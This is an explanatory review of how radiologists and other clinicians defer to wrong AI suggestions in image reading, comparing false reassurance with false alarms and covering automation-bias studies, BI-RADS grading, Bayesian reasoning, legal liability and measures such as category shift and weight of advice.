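# Directional bias in clinicians' reliance on AI suggestions in diagnostic image reading

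## Reading images with AI, and the two directions of error

Radiologists and other clinicians who diagnose from images increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) software that adds suggestions to the image, such as a mark over a suspicious spot or a grade. The US list of authorised AI medical devices passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), and radiology accounts for more of them than any other specialty. Some of the suggestions are wrong, and clinicians sometimes follow them. Their reliance has a directional bias if they follow wrong suggestions more readily in one direction than the other, for instance toward seeing less disease than the patient has.

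Suppose a screening programme calls a woman back for extra views of a small breast mass. An expert panel with the full set of images would call the mass probably benign and have her return in six months. Two equally skilled radiologists each read her mammogram with software that wrongly displays "benign" to the first and "suspicious" to the second. If the first accepts the suggestion, the woman goes back to routine screening, and the mass may go unexamined for a year or more. If the second accepts it, she has a biopsy that the panel would not have ordered. The question is which radiologist is more likely to defer to the software, and how far.

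The reference standard is the answer treated as true. Here it is the panel's verdict; in other cases it is pathology or later follow-up. The wrong "benign" is a false reassurance, an AI error that suggests disease is absent or less severe than it is. The wrong "suspicious" is a false alarm, an AI error that suggests disease is present or more severe than it is. Deference means any movement of the clinician's reading toward the suggestion, partial or complete. Directional asymmetry is a difference in deference between suggestions that would lower the severity of a reading and suggestions that would raise it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes uncritical acceptance of machine advice as "reportedly strongest" when the machine classifies a case as normal. That caution is warranted because few studies have tested both directions under comparable conditions.

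### What the software displays, and when

The simplest AI output is a mark on the image. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers computer-assisted detection, which is software that highlights parts of an image that may be abnormal. In companion guidance, FDA distinguishes this from computer-assisted diagnosis, which goes beyond location to assess the likelihood of disease, or its type, severity or stage. A program that marks lung nodules on a CT scan and gives each one a probability of malignancy does both.

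Other programs display a category from the scale that clinicians use. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes an experiment in which radiologists saw a suggested grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, and could switch on a heatmap of the image. Many displays combine several forms of output. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists saw one score for the whole examination, plus marks, each with its own score. Such a display can show a low overall score together with a mark, and the two then push the radiologist toward opposite conclusions.

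When software can only mark suspected abnormalities, a reader can take reassurance from it only when it leaves something unmarked. How much reassurance is justified depends on what the software looks for. FDA notes that a detection program may cover only one type of abnormality, and lists the user's knowledge of which types it covers among the factors that affect performance. A program built to mark calcifications and masses will not mark an architectural distortion (breast tissue pulled out of shape, with no definite mass), whether or not there is a cancer behind it, so a reader who is reassured by the lack of a mark is relying on a check the program did not perform.

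Timing varies as well. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (2024) lists three arrangements:

- **First reader:** the software analyses the image before the clinician does, and the clinician reviews the candidates it has picked out.
- **Concurrent reader:** the output is available while the clinician reads.
- **Second reader:** the clinician reads alone, and the output appears afterwards as a check.

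When the European Society of Thoracic Imaging published *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), most commercial products for chest imaging had been validated for concurrent or second reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a later variant, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, which became visible only at the consensus meeting on doubtful cases. The top risk score of 10 added an examination to the meeting's list, but a low score could not remove one, although the radiologists at the meeting could see it and might be swayed by it. The workflow itself therefore treated the two directions differently, apart from any psychological bias in the radiologists.

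The timing also determines what researchers can observe. In a second-reader arrangement, the clinician first records a reading without AI, so researchers can see in each case whether it changes afterward. Concurrent reading provides no unaided reading for comparison, so researchers need a separate session without the software. FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases.

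### The vocabulary of error

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader or a program distinguishes people with a disease from those without it. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the disease is present, and specificity is the probability of a negative result when it is absent. A false negative is a negative result when the disease is present, and a false positive is a positive result when it is absent.

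All four terms need a cut-off between "positive" and "negative", and FDA wants it to be a real clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient. A change in the reader's suspicion that doesn't cross the cut-off therefore affects neither measure. If false reassurance from the AI lowers a radiologist's rating from "almost certainly cancer" to "low suspicion", but the radiologist still orders the biopsy, sensitivity doesn't change.

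The terms are also confusing because they apply to both the software's output and the clinician's final reading. Here, false reassurance and false alarm always refer to errors in the software's output. A false reassurance does the patient no harm if the clinician overrules it, but it may lead to a false negative reading if the clinician defers to it.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own evidence. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation.

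In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, omission errors corresponded exactly to false reassurance and commission errors to false alarms, because the prescribing software could only issue an alert about a drug or stay silent. Participants made an omission error when they missed a dangerous prescription because there was no alert, and a commission error when they withheld a safe drug because of a mistaken alert. This correspondence may not hold for other software.

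Once image-reading software can display "benign", a missed cancer can be a commission error as well as an omission error, so the two types of error no longer correspond to false alarms and misses. If the software leaves a cancer on a mammogram unmarked and the radiologist passes over it, the radiologist has made an omission error. If the software labels the same lesion "benign" and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist has made a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. The cancer goes undetected either way, and both cases are false reassurance, implied by the missing mark in the first and stated explicitly in the second. False alarms don't divide this way, since software can hardly raise one without displaying something.

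Definitions also differ between authors. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) ties omission errors to cases where the AI flags nothing, much as Lyell and colleagues do. The joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2019), instead defines omission as failing to notice, or disregarding, an AI tool's failure, and commission as accepting a machine's decision despite evidence to the contrary. Under that definition, a radiologist who accepts a wrong "benign" label without noticing anything amiss seems to make an omission error, while one who sees the lesion's ragged edge and accepts the label anyway makes a commission error. Counts of omission and commission errors are therefore a poor guide to the direction of error unless one also knows what the software displayed.

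### Grades and the decisions attached to them

Many readings end in a grade on an ordinal scale, whose categories are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. The most important such scale here is BI-RADS, whose final assessment categories for an undiagnosed finding run from 1 to 5. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives a likelihood of cancer and a course of action for each category.

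| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |

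The five categories lead to only three courses of action. A push from category 1 to 2, or from 5 to 4, doesn't change the patient's next appointment, but a push of one step from category 3 in either direction does. That is why the woman in the opening example has a category 3 mass. She also had to have been called back already, because radiologists may assign category 3 only after a full diagnostic work-up, not on a screening mammogram (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026, *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*).

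The categories cover very unequal ranges of risk. Category 3 spans two percentage points and category 4 spans ninety-three, so radiologists divide category 4 into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C. A reading can fall from 4C to 4A, a large drop in suspicion, and still count as category 4. Kaplan and Aydemir add that the 2025 edition left the category definitions unchanged, which keeps grades from older experiments comparable with new ones. But the new edition separates assessment from management more firmly, so the last column of the table gives the default management, which a clinician may change for a particular patient.

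Two other scales are common in this field. The Kellgren-Lawrence scale grades knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 (no sign of the disease) to 4 (severe), and surgeons weigh the grade together with pain and function when they consider replacing the joint. The other scale grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, in five steps: no apparent disease, mild, moderate, severe, and proliferative, in which fragile new vessels grow. Screening programmes commonly refer patients to an eye specialist from the moderate stage upward.

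### What each error costs the patient

Accepting false reassurance from AI delays diagnosis. A woman whose cancer is rated category 2 instead of 4 leaves without a biopsy, and the cancer is not investigated until her next screening round or until she notices a symptom. Cancers found between rounds are called interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the comparison group of the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported screening, whose mammograms had standard double reading. Not every interval cancer was misread, since some are invisible or absent at screening. How much a delay worsens the outcome depends on the tumour. Sánchez also cites an estimate that diagnostic error across all of medicine leaves about 795,000 people dead or permanently disabled each year in the United States, but that figure does not isolate misread images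 or misreadings that began with software.

False alarms lead to recalls, further imaging and biopsies. The mildest kind moves a harmless finding from category 2 to category 3, which puts the woman under surveillance. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that follow-up of category 3 findings turned up cancer in about 0.2% at six months and 0.39% at two years, close to the background rate. The next step up, category 4A, leads to biopsy. In a single-centre series of 2,433 biopsied cases from the same review, 1,083 were category 4A, and only about 8.8% of those were malignant. In a multicentre cohort, 70.9% of 4A lesions were benign. Most of those biopsies correctly followed the rules and were not prompted by a software false alarm, but they show that a woman whose finding is wrongly moved from category 3 to 4A is likely to have a biopsy that finds no cancer.

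Overtreatment is a less direct risk in breast imaging because a biopsy comes before surgery and will usually reveal a false alarm. There is less protection when treatment follows from an image grade without a tissue sample. For example, an inflated Kellgren-Lawrence grade could tip a borderline decision toward surgery. Overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have troubled the patient, also leads to needless treatment, but it is not a false alarm because the software has correctly found disease.

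The two errors also differ in how often they occur and how soon anyone finds out. Among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, the false-positive rate was 1.5% both with and without AI support, several times the rate of interval cancers. Most of the women with false positives have a few anxious weeks before getting an all-clear, and the radiologist can learn of the mistake from the work-up. A missed cancer triggers no further test, so the radiologist may not hear of it until a year or two later, if at all.

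## Reasons to expect unequal deference

Radiologists hear of false alarms sooner than of missed cancers, so as they use a program they learn more about its alerts than about what the absence of an alert means. Researchers who study alarm systems have distinguished trust in alerts from trust in the absence of alerts for about two decades. Most of their participants were students watching gauges or searching for digits, so the results should be applied to radiology with caution.

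### Complying with an alert and relying on silence

Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on an alert as if the problem were real, and reliance means taking no action as long as there is no alert. A radiologist who recalls a woman because the software marked her mammogram is complying, and one who sends her home because it marked nothing is relying. If the software is wrong, the radiologist who complies defers to a false alarm, and the one who relies defers to false reassurance.

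A rational user's compliance with a system's alerts should follow the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Reliance on its silence should follow the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. If a program raises many false alarms but misses nothing, its users should therefore comply less with its alerts but keep relying on its silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some students had no alert, and some had a perfect spoken alert. Two other groups had an alert that was wrong on 32 of 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other, and both groups knew which kind to expect.

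Students with the miss-prone aid relied less on its silences, but they responded to its real alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid. False alarms weakened both reliance and the response to alerts. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alert, and their joystick work suffered even while the aid was silent, although its silences were always correct. Of the explanations Dixon and colleagues offer, the one that best fits radiology is that people notice false alarms at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms lower their opinion of the whole system.

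In the same experiment, students went along with 35% of the aid's false alarms but only 5% of its misses. This large asymmetry may reflect the task, which made misses easy to catch. A gauge that left its range stayed out for at least 18 seconds unless the student responded, so one glance during that time would reveal the problem. The students also knew that the aid missed things, and it was wrong in 32 of the 72 cases where it stayed silent, a far higher rate than in any usable screening program.

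Studies have not always replicated the effect of false alarms on reliance. In a simulated baggage-screening task, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* found that participants responded faster to real targets with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, but it found no general asymmetry in speed or accuracy.

Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* reports an experiment closer to medicine, in which people could check the aid's suggestions. 72 students looked for the digit 3 in a blurry picture that disappeared after one second. Each time, an aid displayed either "target" or "no target". Students won or lost 10 points on their answer, and could give up 2 points to see the picture again for three seconds. The instructions described the task as cancer screening for half the students and as sorting two types of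 tissue for the rest.

Students more often paid to re-check "no target" messages than "target" messages, even when both were correct 80% of the time. Framing the task as a search for cancer increased re-checking, especially after "no target". Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people are more afraid of missing something than of reacting to nothing, so they want an all-clear to be more reliable than an alert. If radiologists feel the same way, they should defer less to false reassurance than to false alarms. But students who thought they were sorting tissue also re-checked "no target" more often, which the researchers attribute to the task still being a search for a 3. The experiment also counted second looks, which show distrust but not whether the final answer moved toward a wrong message.

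### Silence gives the reader nothing to check

When the software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can enlarge it, compare it with the other breast and dismiss it. Checking an unmarked mammogram means searching the whole image, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce. This difference could make radiologists defer more to false reassurance than to false alarms, even if they trust marks and the absence of marks equally.

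Incomplete search is common even without AI. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammography lay in areas the radiologist never searched, and that radiologists inspect only about half of an image before deciding it contains no lesion.

Marks can shorten the search further. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 people to find a letter T among Ls on a background that imitated breast tissue, in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. One group saw no marks, and the other two saw a red circle. When a T was present, the circle surrounded it on 75% of trials for one group and 25% for the other, and surrounded an L on the rest.

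| Share of Ts found | Circle on the T | Circle on an L |
|---|---|---|
| Usually accurate circles | 89% | 42% |
| Usually inaccurate circles | 84% | 62% |
| No circles | 63% (all T trials) | 63% (all T trials) |

When the circles were usually accurate, people missed far more of the unmarked targets than people with no help did. Usually inaccurate circles caused no such loss, so the harm occurred when people had good reason to trust the circles. The circles did not produce a matching rise in the opposite error. When no T was present, a circle surrounded an L half the time, yet the rate of correct "absent" answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Benign breast lesions are much harder to tell from cancers than an L is from a T, so radiologists would probably dismiss false alarms less easily than these participants did.

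Every trial with a T also had a circle, so the experiment never tested a target in an unmarked image. It tested a misplaced mark, which is a false alarm at one spot and false reassurance about the rest of the image.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) compared showing no message with showing an explicit all-clear. Students looked for cancers that the researchers had pasted into 30 of 300 normal mammograms. In two of the four experiments, the software displayed a message only when it flagged a possible cancer. In the other two, it also displayed "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the remaining images. Participants over-relied on the software in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when it displayed only alerts and worded them definitely ("Cancer Present"). The researchers had predicted that people would search more thoroughly when no message marked the image as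 clear. When software misses a cancer, showing no message may therefore mislead readers less than an explicit all-clear, though these participants were students with half an hour's experience.

If shortened search is the cause, showing the output after the search should help. It did in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), where participants who searched before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false positives. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), eye tracking showed that radiologists covered less of the breast with AI than without it, which also fits this explanation.

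Readers who spot one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. This finding is called "satisfaction of search" because the original explanation was that a satisfied reader stops looking, but researchers still disagree about whether people do stop early. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that experiments on radiology images refuted that explanation. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, describe the tests as mixed and present new evidence of early stopping from a search for faint faces hidden in forest scenes. If readers instead look at the second abnormality and fail to recognise it, asking radiologists to search for longer would do little good.

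### Prevalence, costs and the reader's threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reader can tell diseased images from healthy ones and how willing the reader is to call disease. The reader calls disease when the evidence in an image exceeds a threshold. Diseased images tend to give stronger evidence than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more disease and produces more false positives, with no change in skill.

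The best threshold depends on how common the disease is and how much each error costs. One can express it as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the image's appearance must be under disease than under health before a positive call is worthwhile:

threshold = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)

Here p is the probability of disease before the reader looks at the image. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If a missed cancer is only as bad as one needless recall, the threshold is 0.995 / 0.005, or 199, and the reader should recall almost nobody. If it is as bad as 100, the threshold falls to about 2.

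Radiologists' behaviour changes with prevalence. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared how radiologists read the same cancers in a test, where half the cases had cancer, and in what they took to be their ordinary work, where about 1% did. They missed cancers in ordinary work that they found in the test. They also had fewer false positives in ordinary work, though not significantly fewer. A higher threshold would produce roughly this pattern. The two settings could have differed in something other than prevalence, but lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the missed cancers, since radiologists should try harder for real patients than for a test.

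AI doesn't remove this effect. Hall quotes Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, as saying that if software took over half of all examinations, prevalence among those left for radiologists would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

When disease is rare, radiologists expect a normal image, so a "normal" output is easier to accept than an alert, which contradicts that expectation. Alerts are easier to accept in an enriched test set, where disease is more common. However, a radiologist who accepts a "normal" output and misses a cancer has deferred to the AI only if they would have caught the cancer unaided.

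The theory also has a standard account of how people use a yes-or-no aid, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call the contingent criterion model. The aid's answer changes the probability of disease, so the person should lower their threshold for reporting disease after a "yes" and raise it after a "no". In experiments, people shift their threshold in the right direction, but by less than they should.

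A shift of that kind does not prove that people reason this way, because any habit of agreeing with the aid would produce one. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether orange or blue dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was correct 93% of the time. Performance came closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies they modelled. They also modelled people settling each disagreement with the aid as if by tossing a coin. A radiologist who did that would give way in half of all disagreements, whether the AI's suggestion was higher or lower than their own reading, and so would show no directional asymmetry.

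### How an ideal reader would respond

Unequal deference can also be correct, because an AI's positive and negative results can differ in strength as evidence. An AI with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity gives a positive result for 95% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, so a positive result is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. It gives a negative result for 5% of people with the disease and 80% of people without it, so a negative result is 0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16 as likely in people with the disease.

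An ideal reader follows Bayes' rule and multiplies the odds of disease by these ratios. Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so a 20% probability equals odds of 0.25. A positive result raises those odds to 1.19, a probability of 54%, and a negative result lowers them to 0.016, a probability of 1.5%.

| Reader's probability before AI | After a positive result | After a negative result |
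|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 54% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 76% | 4% |
| 90% | 98% | 36% |

The negative result always has the larger effect on the odds scale, but in percentage points the larger effect depends on the reader's starting probability. At 20%, the positive result moves the reader 34 points and the negative result about 18. At 40%, both move the reader 36 points, and at 90%, the negative result moves the reader seven times as far as the positive one. A researcher who measured deference in percentage points could therefore find an asymmetry in either direction in a perfectly rational reader, depending on the cases chosen.

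This ideal reader will also be misled, because they can't tell which of the AI's results are wrong. A wrong negative divides their odds by 16, just as a correct one does. If radiologists believe that a program has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, they ought to defer more to its false negatives than to its false positives, at least on the odds scale. For a program with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75, so the ideal reader defers more to false positives. Bias is therefore a departure from the response that the AI's accuracy justifies, not inequality alone, and a statistical test for it needs that response as its baseline.

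The aid in Patterson and Kunar's experiments had no such imbalance. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so an alert doubled the odds of cancer and the lack of one halved them. But because 90% of the images were normal, only 18% of its alerts were correct, compared with 95% of its negative results. Predictive values depend on both the strength of the AI's evidence and the prevalence of disease, so a user who judges a program by how often its alerts are right is partly judging prevalence.

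The gap is much wider in screening. With 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the AI in the worked example would be right in about one alert out of 43 and wrong in about one negative result out of 3,200. A radiologist who worked with it for a year would see hundreds of false alarms for every false reassurance. Some disregard for its alerts would then be sensible, even though Dixon and colleagues might see it as the "cry wolf" effect.

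Suppose an ideal reader orders a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 2%, the boundary between BI-RADS categories 3 and 4. A positive result from the same AI changes the decision to biopsy for any woman whose unaided probability was between 0.43% and 2%. A negative result changes it to no biopsy for any woman whose unaided probability was between 2% and about 25%. Whether the reader changes more decisions toward biopsy or away from it then depends on how many women fall into each range.

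All of these figures assume that the AI's evidence is independent of the reader's. Among patients with the disease, the AI must be no more likely to miss cases the reader finds difficult than other cases. Among patients without it, the AI must be no more likely to flag cases that look suspicious to the reader. This is doubtful when both examine the same image, because a faint cancer in dense tissue, for example, is hard for either to see.

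Suppose that one cancer in ten looks normal to the radiologist, and that the AI detects only 60% of those. It can still reach 95% sensitivity overall by detecting almost 99% of the others. If specificity stays at 80%, a woman whose mammogram looks normal to the radiologist is half as likely to get a negative AI result if she has cancer as if she does not (0.40 / 0.80). A negative result therefore halves her odds of cancer, instead of dividing them by 16 as the overall figures imply. A positive result triples her odds. The radiologist should therefore adjust more for a positive result than for a negative one, the reverse of what the overall figures imply. A radiologist who took the 95% at face value would be far too reassured by a negative result, even without any psychological preference for negative results.

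In the extreme case, a cancer may show up only as a type of abnormality the program was not built to mark. The absence of a mark then gives no information about whether that cancer is present and should not change the clinician's estimate of the odds.

### The legal incentive

A radiologist also has to think about how a decision would look in court. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this by recruiting members of the public, rather than radiologists, to act as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another of 682 read about one who missed a cancer. In each group, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If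 AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors told that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

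In the brain-bleed case, overruling a correct flag raised the radiologist's perceived liability by about 17 percentage points compared with having no AI (p = 0.01). When the AI also missed the bleed, perceived liability was not significantly lower than with no AI (p = 0.33). These results give a radiologist who fears a lawsuit a reason to act on alerts, but little reason to rely on the AI when it flags nothing. Baird describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

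When jurors in the brain-bleed case knew that half of the AI's flags were wrong, they no longer penalised a radiologist for overruling one. When they knew that only 1% of its negative results were wrong, agreeing with a negative result became a real defence, which gives radiologists more reason to rely on the AI when it flags nothing. The effects were weaker in the cancer case. The proportion of wrong flags may well be much higher than 50% in screening software, so a radiologist whose lawyer could present that figure might face less legal risk for overruling a flag than the results without disclosed error rates suggest.

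In every version of the experiment, the radiologist had missed real disease, so the results cannot show whether jurors would also punish a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and caused a healthy patient to have a needless biopsy. The researchers also did not observe any radiologists reading images, so the claim that fear of liability changes readings is an inference from what mock jurors said.

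In the follow-up study that Penn State describes, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI output. This second-reader workflow may therefore make it legally safer to overrule an alert, and so weaken the incentive to defer to false alarms.

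The preference for doctors who follow AI advice also appears outside the United States and among physicians. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave US adults, German adults and German physicians a case about a chemotherapy dose. When the AI's advice matched standard care, all three groups judged a doctor more reasonable for accepting it than for rejecting it. German physicians, for example, rated acceptance at 6.03 and rejection at 5.31 on a seven-point scale. When the advice departed from standard care, the groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Dosing is very different from image reading, but the result suggests that the penalty for disagreeing with AI depends partly on what the AI recommended.

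### Where the predictions conflict

The accounts differ most in what they predict about a cancer that the software leaves unmarked. If radiologists search less when the software marks nothing, they should miss more of these cancers than they would alone. If they fear omissions, they should search harder when the software finds nothing. The students who re-checked the all-clear could do so by pressing a button and looking again at a picture of nine digits. A radiologist would have to search several detailed images again for a cancer that is absent more than 99% of the time in screening. The fear of missing something therefore probably protects patients mainly when a second look takes little effort.

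When the AI wrongly marks healthy tissue, a radiologist may act on the mark without believing it. They can inspect the spot, and they know from experience that most marks are false, so their suspicion of cancer may hardly rise. They may still recall the woman, because dismissing a mark that turned out to be right would look bad in court. A study would then find little deference to false alarms if it recorded only suspicion ratings, but a good deal if it recorded recalls.

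When the software labels a lesion "benign" after the radiologist has already noticed it, there is nothing left to search for, so the search account predicts no particular asymmetry. Fear of omission gives the radiologist a reason to resist the label, and so does the legal incentive, unless the radiologist expects jurors to hear how rarely the software's negative results are wrong. But an ideal reader who trusted the software's 95% sensitivity would greatly lower their estimate of the chance of cancer. If radiologists deferred equally to wrong "benign" and wrong "suspicious" labels from such a program, they could still be biased toward giving its "benign" labels too little weight.

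Prevalence affects all three cases. Cancer is rare in screening, so radiologists expect a normal image and are more inclined to accept false reassurance from the AI. That expectation weakens in a test set where half the patients have cancer. The same radiologists could therefore defer more to false alarms in the laboratory but more to false reassurance at work.

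## Measuring partial movement on an ordinal scale

To test these predictions, researchers have to measure how far a wrong suggestion moves a reading. The simplest method, counting only exact matches with the AI, misses partial movement. Suppose a radiologist would rate a mammogram BI-RADS 2 unaided, the AI wrongly suggests 5, and the radiologist settles on 4. The woman has a biopsy instead of returning to routine screening, but researchers using this method would record that the radiologist did not follow the AI.

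*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with a slightly broader rule, under which radiology residents showed automation bias if either their BI-RADS category or their recommended management matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A move from 2 to 4 can count under this rule, since categories 4 and 5 both call for a biopsy. A move from 2 to 3 with six-month follow-up would not count, because neither the category nor the management matches the AI's. The remaining answers were supposed to match the ground truth, so a 3 that is neither the AI's answer nor the correct one doesn't clearly fit either group.

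Exact matching can also overcount reliance. A radiologist who would have answered 5 without AI matches a suggested 5 without changing their rating. Researchers need an unaided reading of the same image to tell deference from agreement.

### Counting the categories moved

When an unaided reading is available, the most direct measure is the signed category shift, which is the final category minus the unaided one. The radiologist who went from 2 to 4 has a shift of +2. To compare the two directions, a researcher can reverse the sign whenever the AI's suggestion was lower than the unaided reading, so that a positive number always means movement toward the suggestion.

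*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) reports shifts of this kind among radiologists who graded lesions with and without an AI system. Most grades stayed the same. Those that changed tended to move up when the lesion was malignant, as they should with a useful system. An upward shift is therefore evidence of misplaced deference only if the AI's suggestion was wrong and higher than the radiologist's unaided grade.

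A shift also doesn't show why the reader moved. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents gave reasons for changing their answers after they saw the AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and unclear or other reasons. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Movement toward a wrong suggestion counts as deference in all these cases, even though a resident who looks again and sees a new finding has done more than trust the AI.

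Averages can hide where on the scale ratings moved. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this by comparing suspicion ratings across an entire ordinal scale. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Recording only whether the reader diagnosed an aneurysm would have missed any change from "unremarkable" to mild suspicion.

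In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues report a different score, the "degree of bias" in BI-RADS ratings. When the suggested category was too high, the mean score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. RSNA published a chart of the score with its press release, but neither the chart's caption nor the paper's abstract defines the score.

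The score can't be the average number of categories by which a radiologist's rating was off per mammogram. Two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 differ by at most 4, so a group could average 4.0 only if practically every radiologist scored the maximum, and the standard deviation of 1.8 shows that they did not. The score may be a total over several mammograms, or a count of mammograms that the radiologist rated too high. If it is a total, a radiologist who rated four mammograms one category too high would score the same as one who rated a single mammogram four categories too high.

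The caption also splits the score by whether the AI was correct. This suggests that the score measures distance from the reference standard, since a correct suggestion can't pull anyone toward an error. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared reading with and without the AI. Whatever its unit, the score therefore cannot separate movement caused by the suggestion from mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

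### Weight of advice

A shift of one category means different things depending on how far away the suggestion was. If the AI suggested the next category, the reader has adopted its answer. If it suggested a category four steps away, the reader has gone a quarter of the way. Psychologists who study advice correct for this with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

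The ratio comes from experiments in which a person estimates a quantity, sees someone else's estimate and can then revise their own. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a person who first says 150, receives the advice 163 and ends at 155. They moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they went past it.

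People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 from earlier research, and 0.54 from a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm's help. It also cites 0.5 as a rough benchmark for rational use, if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. The estimates of an AI and a radiologist who look at the same mammogram may not be independent.

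The same mean weight can result from very different behaviour, so readers can't tell how people responded to advice if a study reports only the mean. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, people sometimes decline advice outright, sometimes adopt it outright, and otherwise compromise. Suppose radiologists who would answer 2 see an incorrect suggestion of 5, and their mean weight on the suggestion is 1/3. They may all have moved to category 3, in which case all the women get six-month follow-up they don't need. Or a third of the radiologists may have moved to 5 while the others stayed at 2, in which case a third of the women get an unnecessary biopsy and the rest are unaffected.

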